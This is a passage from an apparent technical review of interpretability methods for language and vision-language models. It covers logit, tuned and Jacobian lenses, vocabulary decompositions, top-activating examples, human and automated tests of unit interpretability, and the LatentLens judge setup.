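For a hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the logit lens computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$, as though the remaining layers did nothing. The tuned lens of 2023 adds a correction, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. Researchers train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to match the model's final predictions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), in summarizing that work, lists OPT among the models on which the plain logit lens fails entirely. DePALM's language model belongs to the OPT family, so it matters that Parekh and colleagues took their main results from the last layer.

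Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, it can learn to do so from early clues, before the model has computed the answer. On a question that requires an intermediate step, the lens may then give the final answer at layers where the model is still computing that step.

The constant $b_\ell$ also belongs to the whole hidden state rather than to any direction within it. Subtracting the map's output for $h_\ell$ from its output for $h_\ell + u$ cancels the constant and leaves $A_\ell u$. Only the matrix can therefore help interpret a direction, and in one large model it has very little effect in early layers.

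### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first third of the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant term that the tuned lens adds. The two methods should therefore give nearly the same words for a direction in those layers.

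Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what later layers do instead of training a map to predict the output. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of a very small change in the $j$-th number at layer $\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues compute these matrices by backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, on 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. They then average over prompts and over pairs of positions:

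$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the small change and $t'$ is the same or a later position. The average therefore covers effects on words the model might write further on as well as on the next one. For a hidden state, the lens is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

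and for a direction one ranks the entries of $W_U \Gamma J_\ell u$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

In the worked example, the Jacobian is the quarter turn, so it turns $u$ into $(0,1)$ and recovers the total scores. Real layers respond differently in different contexts, and averaging can hide these differences. Suppose the layers leave $u = (1,0)$ unchanged in half of all contexts and turn it into $(0,1)$ in the other half. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with scores of 2 for "the", 1.25 for "black", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". This ranks "black" above "dog", although "dog" comes first in half of the contexts.

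Gurnee and colleagues average across prompts to separate a model's general disposition to say a word from how it uses a concept in one prompt. This also suits interpreting a direction, which isn't specific to one prompt either.

A Jacobian is also accurate only for small changes. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) had this problem when estimating how visual tokens affect a model's answer to a fixed question. The response resembled a smoothed step, flat in most places and steep in between, so the slope estimates were noisy.

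### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 must work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". With the J-lens, the top tokens were "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower 58% of the network, and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards.

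To compare the methods systematically, the researchers counted how often the known concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, for a range of values of $k$. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, rhymes in poetry, and typing errors. The tuned lens did worst on every set and recovered almost none of the concepts for associations and poetry. Intervening on the J-lens directions also had larger effects.

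Depth explains much of the pattern. None of the methods gave meaningful words in the first third of the network. The J-lens's advantage was clearest between about 38% and 58% of the depth. After that, the logit lens became increasingly useful, and by the last few layers all three methods agreed. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful in practice. For a direction from a late layer, multiplying by the unembedding matrix may be good enough.

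These tests used whole hidden states, and every target had a single-token name, so they show less about directions from a dictionary. Still, the lens is easy to apply to a direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by their dot products with a direction after the Jacobian correction and reports the highest and lowest. It also approximates the direction as a sum of a few token vectors from the lens. The tokens in that sum can be less repetitive than the ranked list, because once "dog" is included, adding "dogs" barely improves the approximation.

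### Independent checks

The code repository *JLence* rebuilds the method from a written description and includes tests on four smaller language models. One prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table gives the rank of "Paris" in the full vocabulary, with 0 as the top rank.

| Model | Rank with the J-lens | Rank with the logit lens in middle layers |
|---|---|---|
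| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 in layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 in layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 in layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 |

In Gemma-2-9b, the logit lens also put "Paris" first, but six layers later. *J-Space* (2026) describes a separate test on Gemma-3-4b, using a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the J-lens, while the logit lens gave "spider" only after layer 26. The two reproductions agree with Gurnee and colleagues about the middle layers, but each comparison used a single prompt.

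The J-lens doesn't always do better than the logit lens. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction, and the logit lens did as well or better in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 19 of the 7B model, though, the J-lens matched in 10.7% of cases and the logit lens in 2.7%. But matching the output is an odd test of a method meant to find intermediate concepts. On a similar test with Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens did worst of the three lenses through most of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't regard that as a fault.

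*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the J-lens with plain projection on another model, Minerva-7B. The two methods disagreed mainly in the first third of the network and less towards the output. As the paper notes, a count of disagreements doesn't show which method is right.

A more serious criticism is that the top tokens depend on the language of the texts used for averaging. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one Jacobian lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states. In Ministral-3-8B, the top tokens differed for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1–10% when the lenses were fitted on different texts in the same language. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts, and fitting each lens on 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference.

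Some of these disagreements are harmless. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, one lens gave "London" and the other gave the Chinese word for London. But this example shows that the language of a word list is weak evidence about the language of the computation behind it. The plain logit lens isn't fitted to texts, so its word lists don't depend on a choice of fitting texts, though it has the biases already described.

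*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) questions the average over positions. A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' size, mainly a position's effect on itself and the effects to or from a few special positions. The paper treats the remaining pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out.

### Applying the correction to images

In a vision-language model, later layers may process visual tokens differently from words, so a Jacobian averaged over text may not suit them. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) adapts the method in two ways. Its L-Lens groups the language model's positions into image, text and formatting tokens, weights each group equally in the average, and measures effects only at text positions. Its V-Lens runs the gradient calculation back through the whole language model and the connector into the visual encoder.

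The V-Lens can produce word lists for directions inside the encoder, which plain vocabulary projection cannot, by treating the connector and the language model as one long set of later layers. By the reasoning in the worked example, a linear approximation has to cover the most computation for these directions, so their word lists need particularly careful checking.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* applied a Jacobian lens to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model that stayed frozen while an image adapter was trained. In one photograph, the lens gave "dog" for the patches showing a dog from layer 12 onwards, and "grass" for the patches showing grass. The cosine between the average visual token and the average text token rose with depth, from 0.02 before the first layer to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. The two kinds of token therefore occupy very different parts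 of the space at the input, where a method tuned to words is likely to describe image directions poorly.

### What a list of tokens cannot express

Even after correcting for later layers, the list still contains only single tokens, because each row of $W_U$ belongs to one token. Many words consist of several tokens. On a transcript in which a model considers blackmail, the top J-lens tokens included "black" and "ext". Without context, "black" at the top of a direction's list could mean the colour or the beginning of "blackmail".

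Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the lens to longer words. Their template lens starts with passages that stop just before a chosen word $w$ would naturally appear. From the average hidden state at the end of those passages, $\mu_w$, they compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over the passages for all words, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that separates contexts leading to $w$ from other contexts.

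With a list of about 12,700 words, the template lens gave "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. On 126 multi-step questions, it did about equally well whether the hidden concept took one token or four, while the J-lens got much worse as the number of tokens grew. But the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words kept appearing near the top until the researchers removed them. It also can't find words that aren't on its list. LatentLens doesn't need a fixed list of output tokens because it compares visual tokens with the vectors of words in context.

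Some concepts have no suitable word. A direction in a vision-language model might represent an object's position in the upper left of the picture, a fine woven texture, or the spacing between several objects. The multiplication still produces a score for every token, so there is always a top fifteen. The list may contain vaguely related words or none that make sense, and the projection doesn't indicate which. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret some J-lens lists. They don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meanings they failed to recognise.

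A familiar word can also be missing from the list while the model uses the property it names. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 for the next word of a passage written in the past tense, it continued the passage correctly, but "past" did not appear in the J-lens lists for the passage. When they instead asked it when the events took place, "past" appeared. A word's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

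The same study suggests how much of a direction such lists might leave out. The researchers made a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about the concept and subtracting the average vector for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector with 16 token directions from the J-lens. These directions accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported about the concept, so the words still matter, but they describe only the part of a direction that is easiest for the model to put into words.

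### The next word and the current content

Even a clear word list may describe what the model is about to write rather than what is in the image. For example, a direction that is active after "a photograph of a" could raise the scores of "dog", "man" and "street" because captions often continue that way, without representing any of them. A researcher who sees only the words might think the direction represents a mixture of dogs, people and streets.

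This risk is greater in late layers. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence containing "crookedly" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the token "ook", the J-lens gave "orange" across a range of layers, but in the final layers it gave "edly", the next piece of the word. So the layers that plain vocabulary projection decodes most reliably are also the ones that most strongly represent the next token.

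The same caution applies to the "dog" concepts from DePALM, which come from the last layer, where the model predicts "dog". Taking directions from somewhat earlier layers, or from the visual tokens themselves, reduces the influence of the next word and makes the Jacobian correction more important.

### Several senses of one token

A list can mix meanings because a single token can have several. Every use of "bug" shares one row of $W_U$, so a high score for "bug" could come from insects, faulty software or both. He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism to compare their English and Chinese lenses. The method splits the rows of $W_U$ into smaller parts.

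It trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix and not on the model's activations. The row for token $v$ becomes

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, the $d_i$ are feature directions shared by the whole vocabulary, $z_{v,i}$ gives the amount of each feature in this row, and $r_v$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Taking the dot product of both sides with a vector $\tilde h$ that is ready for the unembedding matrix splits the token's score in the same way:

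$$w_v \cdot \tilde h = \mu \cdot \tilde h + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(d_i \cdot \tilde h) + r_v \cdot \tilde h$$

For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scored "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The features together contributed 20.43 to this difference, and the unexplained part contributed −0.06. The features that contributed most were about software defects. He and colleagues name each feature from the tokens whose rows contain the most of it. The names still come from a vocabulary, but each draws on a group of related tokens.

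To test whether the features separate senses, the researchers used CoarseWSD-20, a collection of sentences labelled with the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose contributions distinguished it best in training sentences, then used them to predict the sense in new sentences. Accuracy, with each sense weighted equally, was 89.9%, 92.3% and 79.8% in three models, compared with about 41% when the labels were shuffled. A simple classifier using the full vector did better, at 92.0–97.1%. The features therefore add no information about the sense beyond what the full vector contains, but they show which parts of the score the sense affects.

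The reconstruction is good but far from perfect. Across six models, 71.6% to 81.2% of the reconstructed differences between two tokens' scores had the right sign and an error of less than half the true value. The best simpler method for each model scored 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points lower. But when He and colleagues replaced the whole unembedding matrix of Gemma-4-E2B with its reconstruction, the top token stayed the same for only 33% of hidden states. The features also vary between training runs, so an individual feature is a convenient unit of description but not necessarily a natural one.

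He et al. decomposed scores for hidden states. Because the formula is linear, one could substitute $\Gamma u$ for $\tilde h$ to check whether a direction $u$ raises the score for "bug" through the software features or the insect features. This would help interpret a single ambiguous word, but it would not separate two concepts that the direction itself combines.

### Several concepts in one direction

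If $u$ is the sum of a direction for dogs and a direction for trucks, $W_U u$ is the sum of their scores. The top of the list may then alternate between animals and vehicles. If the truck part is weaker, its words may not reach the top fifteen, and $u$ will appear to be only about dogs.

Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method for neurons that tries to recover the separate parts. It is called ROTATE and starts from an observation about kurtosis, which measures how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values. For token scores $z$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,

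$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\text{average of } (z-m)^4}{s^4}$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A vector that strongly raises a few related tokens and barely affects the rest has a much higher kurtosis. Earlier work had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each represent a single concept. Compared with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, the median kurtosis of these neurons was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

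Given a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a nearby vector $v$ of the same length with higher kurtosis. It minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. Without it, the search could return any direction with a few strong words. Avrahamy and colleagues call each vector they find a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again. They ran 50 searches for each weight vector. The search uses only the model's weights, so it requires no text.

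They then tested whether the channels describe what activates the neuron. A language model described each channel using its top 50 tokens and top-activating texts, then wrote 40 new texts that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the neutral ones. Depending on the model and layer, 46–71% of channels passed, compared with 33–49% of descriptions based on sparse-autoencoder features and 17–25% for a random baseline. A simpler method that repeatedly took the top tokens from the original list and masked them did no better than chance on Gemma-2, so dividing a mixed word list into groups is evidently not enough to recover the concepts behind it.

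Avrahamy and colleagues tested only 100 neurons per layer, and they chose layers where vocabulary projection works relatively well. The search is also biased towards what the vocabulary can express, so it would probably miss a component for texture or layout, as an ordinary word list would. The method finds channels without any text, but the descriptions used top-activating examples as well as words.

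In a further test, a judge model compared two kinds of overall neuron description. One was built from the channels, and the other from the neuron's 20 top-activating texts and its top tokens. The two did almost equally well on the texts with the strongest activations. The channel descriptions did clearly better on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, which the other descriptions had not covered.

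## Retrieving top-activating examples and testing them on people

Avrahamy and colleagues found that a description based on a neuron's top-activating texts can miss what activates it less strongly. Ranking inputs by activation is simple but involves several choices, each of which affects how much of a direction's behaviour a person sees.

### The procedure and its choices

To retrieve top-activating examples, a researcher takes these steps:

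1. Choose a dataset of images or texts.
2. Run each input through the model and compute the direction's activation at every position, meaning every patch of an image or every token of a text.
3. Reduce these activations to one number per input.
4. Rank the inputs by that number.
5. Display the first $k$, often between 5 and 20.
6. Mark the patches or tokens where the direction is active.

The dataset limits how precisely top-activating examples can show what a unit (a single neuron, or one channel of a convolutional network) responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, imagine a unit that is sensitive to feathers. Its top images in ImageNet would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. A dataset that also contained pillows and feather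 boas would help the viewer tell these apart. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, warn that a neuron with consistent examples in one dataset may respond to a different concept in another.

Researchers don't always compute the activation the same way. For sparse autoencoders, Shu and colleagues write the ranking as a dot product between a text's hidden vector and the direction's row in the decoder, but the autoencoder's own activations come from its encoder. The two calculations can select different texts, so researchers should state which one they used when they publish examples.

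The third step can change which photograph ranks first. Suppose each photograph has 576 patches, and a direction has an activation of 9 on the six patches that show a dog's collar in one photograph and 0 on the rest. In a photograph of a carpet, it has an activation of 0.5 on every patch. Taking the maximum ranks the collar photograph first, with 9 against 0.5, while taking the mean ranks the carpet first, with 0.5 against 0.09. The maximum favours small objects and isolated errors, and the mean favours textures and backgrounds. Parekh and colleagues didn't have to choose between them in their main experiments because they took only one vector from each photograph.

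Marking the active positions matters most for long inputs, where the relevant word is easy to miss. Foote and colleagues worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. They found the token with the highest activation, added the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reached at least half of its value in the full text, and dropped all earlier tokens. According to Shu and colleagues, a similar pruning step for sparse-autoencoder features finds more of the relevant examples but is less precise.

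It can be necessary to see weaker activations too, and some tools show them. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing sparse-autoencoder features, displays a histogram of randomly sampled non-zero activations beside the top examples.

### A rare kind and a common kind

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 images. Ten images of kind A activate a direction at about 9.5, 1,000 images of kind B activate it at about 4.5, and the remaining 8,990 don't activate it.

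The top ten images are all of kind A, but B makes up 1,000 of the 1,010 activating images (99%) and 4,500 of the 4,595 units of total activation (about 98%). Someone who sees only the top five or ten images would conclude that the direction represents A.

Showing the top 20 images instead of the top five would reveal both kinds, but only because A has just ten images. If A had 100, the top 20 would all be A. Drawing five images at random from those that activate the direction has the opposite problem, since about 95% of draws would contain only B. A safer method is to divide the range of activations into bands of equal width and show a few images from each band that contains any. With bands two units wide, the viewer would see some images with activations between 4 and 6 and others between 8 and 10. The number of images in each band should appear beside them, or the viewer might think A and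 B are equally common.

A threshold can hide B as effectively as a short list. Parekh and colleagues set the cut-off for their dog concepts at half of the maximum activation. Here that would be half of 9.5, or 4.75, so every image of kind B would count as inactive. A check with this threshold would find the direction right about A 100% of the time.

B better describes what the direction usually responds to, while A better describes the images it affects most strongly, since adding $\alpha u$ to the residual stream has roughly twice the direct effect when $\alpha$ is 9.5. A and B may also have something in common that neither label captures. For example, if A were close-ups of dogs' faces and B were photographs with a dog in the distance, the weaker examples would show that the direction responds to dogs in general.

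### From examples to a written description

A person can look at examples for a few hundred directions, but a sparse autoencoder may have hundreds of thousands. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 from examples.

The method first gives GPT-4 some of a neuron's top-activating texts, with the activation on each token, and asks for a short description of what they have in common. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

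Because the second stage uses new texts, a description can't score well just by repeating details of the examples. But the score still depends heavily on how researchers choose the new texts. For the direction with kinds A and B, we can compare the descriptions "kind A" and "kind B" on two test sets. We assume that the model predicts the right activation for the kind named in the description and zero for everything else. One test set contains five top images and five random ones, and among the random ones, one is of kind B and four are inactive. The other test set contains all 10,000 images.

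| Description | Correlation on five top and five random images | Correlation on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Kind B | −0.05 | 0.98 |

A description based only on the top examples scores very well if the test also favors top examples, but poorly on the whole dataset. A description can also score very well on the whole dataset while missing A, the kind with the strongest activations. Reporting the two scores separately is more informative than combining them.

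Foote and colleagues replaced the written description with a graph, which is easier to search. For each neuron in a six-layer language model, they recorded which tokens activate it and which preceding tokens must also be present. They also used another language model to suggest substitutes for the important tokens and kept those that still produced at least half of the original activation, which extends the examples a little beyond the dataset. To test a graph, they built it from ten of the neuron's top 20 texts and used it to predict where in the other ten the activation would exceed half of the neuron's maximum. The graphs predicted this better than two simpler methods, one of which was a table of activating tokens. Because all 20 texts came from the top of the ranking, this test could not have detected a kind B.

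Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the classical pipeline for automated explanation generally follows Bills and colleagues. The details now vary more. Instead of predicting a number for every token, a model can sort whole passages into those that should activate the direction and those that shouldn't, which takes less compute. Writing new texts from the description, as in Avrahamy and colleagues' test of vocabulary channels, can cover cases missing from the dataset, but if the model writes only typical examples of "dog", the test will miss that the direction is also active on toy dogs. For image directions, the describing model has to accept images as input, and its mistakes in recognising what they show affect the score.

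### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who had seen a unit's top-activating images could predict its activation on new ones. They compared real photographs with synthetic images, made by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Many researchers had expected the synthetic images to be more informative because they should contain only what activates the unit.

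The network was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each unit was a feature map, averaged over the image to give one number. In a typical trial, participants saw nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought would activate the unit strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

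In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with real photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with real photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, 92% correct would mean that they knew it in 84% of trials.

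A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Real photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One with high activation | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activation | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |

A single top-activating photograph is therefore much less useful than a set that includes contrasting examples. Three participants said that the photographs with low activations were important to their decisions. Contrasting examples are harder to choose for a sparse autoencoder. Most of its directions have an activation of exactly zero on most images, so the images at the bottom of the ranking are arbitrary.

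People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Whether the researchers chose especially clear feature maps or picked them at random also made no significant difference. This is reassuring because papers often show only their clearest examples.

But participants could choose the right photograph by matching colours or general appearance, without being able to name what the unit represents. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the correct image, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. They also designed the task to be as easy as possible, so 92% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

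### Finding the part of the image that matters

When the task is to match whole photographs, a participant who thinks the unit responds to birds will usually choose correctly even if it responds only to feathers. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task to separate such possibilities.

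In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eyes should reject the copy in which the square covers them.

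The study involved 323 crowd workers, and the analysis included 50 for each type of reference image. The two first authors also completed all the trials as experts. Besides real photographs and synthetic images, the researchers tested a mixture of both and photographs blurred everywhere except the patch most important to the unit.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
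| Real photographs, mixture or blurred photographs | between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% |

Reference images of any type raised accuracy by only six or seven percentage points. Participants did better than 50% without them because a square over the main object usually matters more than one over empty background. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time. The experts did only one to six percentage points better than the crowd workers, so inattention can't explain the small effect.

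Blurring the reference photographs showed participants exactly where to look in each image, yet they did no better than with ordinary photographs. This experiment therefore gives no evidence that marking the active region, the last step of the retrieval procedure, improves predictions, though it may still help someone who is trying to name a concept.

Accuracy varied widely between units. One of the easier ones seemed to respond to yellow and black together, which was clearly visible in both the reference images and the test photographs. Participants also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The squares were all 90 pixels wide, so they could not isolate features much smaller than that. Even with these reservations, people are much better at using top-activating photographs to recognise another strongly activating photograph than at using them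 to work out which part of it the unit responds to.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

InceptionV1 is an old and fairly small network, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph choice test on nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Two were trained in the style of CLIP, like the image encoders in many vision-language models, on 400 million captioned images.

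More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks. With real photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither more parameters nor more training data made the units easier to interpret, and the newer architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. In the two CLIP networks, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet.

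The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation instead of the very top, with matching changes at the low end. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with real photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not necessarily easy to interpret in the harder one.

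The 99th percentile is a high activation, but in a dataset of over a million images, more than 10,000 lie above it. Participants had seen at most nine of these as references. Their knowledge of the unit evidently covered a very small part of its range.

Accuracy may fall because the images change in kind, as in the example with A and B. If a unit had the same proportions on ImageNet, the top 0.1% of images would be of kind A, and B would fill the next 10%. The reference images would all show A, while the photographs from the 99th percentile would show B, so participants couldn't be expected to choose correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this and found that the activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. That makes two separate kinds unlikely, but the content of the images could still change gradually as activation falls. Two photographs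 are also harder to compare when their activations are closer together, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the units have several meanings.

### Replacing the participants with an image-similarity model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automates the choice between two photographs using DreamSim, a model trained to rate how similar two images look to people.

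Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images with high and low activations, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new photograph $q$ and the images in $E$. For a new photograph with high activation, $q^+$, and one with low activation, $q^-$, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units in the human data. The probability is high if each new photograph looks more like the references from its own end of the ranking. Averaging over 20 pairs of photographs gives the unit's machine interpretability score.

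This score had a correlation of 0.98 with the average human accuracy for each network in the 2023 study. For individual units, the correlation was 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 that the researchers estimated from the noise in the human data. They also tested the score on units that nobody had rated. In GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they chose the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, people were more accurate on the high-scoring units, and the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.85.

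The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores. In an exploratory comparison, the researchers found no systematic difference between the original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This is disappointing because sparse autoencoders are meant to make directions easier to interpret, but the comparison was a small part of the study and covered image classifiers, not vision-language models.

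The formula uses only which images are at each end of a unit's ranking, yet it predicts people's accuracy in the original task almost as well as the noise allows. Directions whose top images look alike therefore score higher on both measures. A direction for reddish backgrounds should do well, while one for "things sold at a market" might do badly because fruit, shoes and carpets have little visible in common. Zimmermann and colleagues found that even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour.

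### Tests of written descriptions and output

Participants in these experiments never had to predict the network's output. The study with covered photographs tested which part of an image causes a unit's activation, but not how that activation affects later layers. In a vision-language model, someone could correctly identify every image that activates a direction and still not know which words it makes more likely. The experiments tested individual neurons and channels in image classifiers, so the accuracies may not apply to directions from a dictionary.

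*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to the way researchers label such directions. In its pilot study, four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, interpreted 100 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features. For each feature, they saw sets of four images without being told which method had produced them. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The researchers also used CLIP's text encoder to measure how much the descriptions differed between raters.

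The paper's proposed method, EnergyDPS, received the highest ratings from both the people and the AI models. But all the methods generated new images instead of retrieving real ones, so the pilot doesn't show how well ordinary top-activating examples would have done. The raters also didn't predict activations on new images. Several people can agree on a clear description of four images, as they would for four images of kind A, without knowing what else activates the feature.

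## Reading image positions as words, scored by a judge model

A researcher can start from a position in an image instead of a direction. A visual token usually corresponds to a small patch of the image, so people can see which words should describe it. If the patch shows a dog's ear, a good method should turn the vector at that position into words such as "ear", "fur" or "dog". To test a method, researchers take the vector from some layer of the language model, use the method to produce a few words for it, and ask a person or a judge model whether the words fit the patch.

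This test reads a whole hidden state, not one learned direction. If a dictionary writes the state as $h = \sum_k v_k u_k + r$, where $r$ is the part it fails to reconstruct, then, leaving normalisation aside,

$$W_U h = \sum_k v_k\, W_U u_k + W_U r$$

One large component can dominate the decoded words, so a state may decode badly even if most of the directions in it would decode well alone. A state may also decode to "dog" because several directions each slightly raise the score for "dog". The percentages from such tests therefore don't measure how many directions have sensible word lists. But if the unembedding matrix is a poor match for image positions at some layer, it is probably also a poor match for directions found at that layer, such as the "dog" concepts that Parekh and colleagues extracted from visual tokens.

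### Comparing patches with words in captions

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced the unembedding matrix with a large collection of words in context. They took 2.99 million short descriptions of parts of photographs from the Visual Genome dataset and ran them through the language model. They stored the words' hidden vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer.

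For a visual token, LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns the words and captions they came from. For a patch showing a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The stored vector can come from a different layer than the visual token. Every use of a word has its own vector, so the method can also separate the senses of "bug", which share one row in the unembedding matrix.

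Krojer and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods, the logit lens and EmbeddingLens. EmbeddingLens looks for the closest input embeddings, which don't depend on context.

The experiments covered 15 models. Nine paired each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). In these nine, only the connector was trained, on detailed image captions. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

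### The judge

The judge was GPT-5, a model from OpenAI. For each of 100 patches from 100 photographs, it saw the whole image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the top five words from one method. It sorted the words that fitted into three groups:

- Concrete words name something visible in the box.
- Abstract words describe a related idea, activity or quality.
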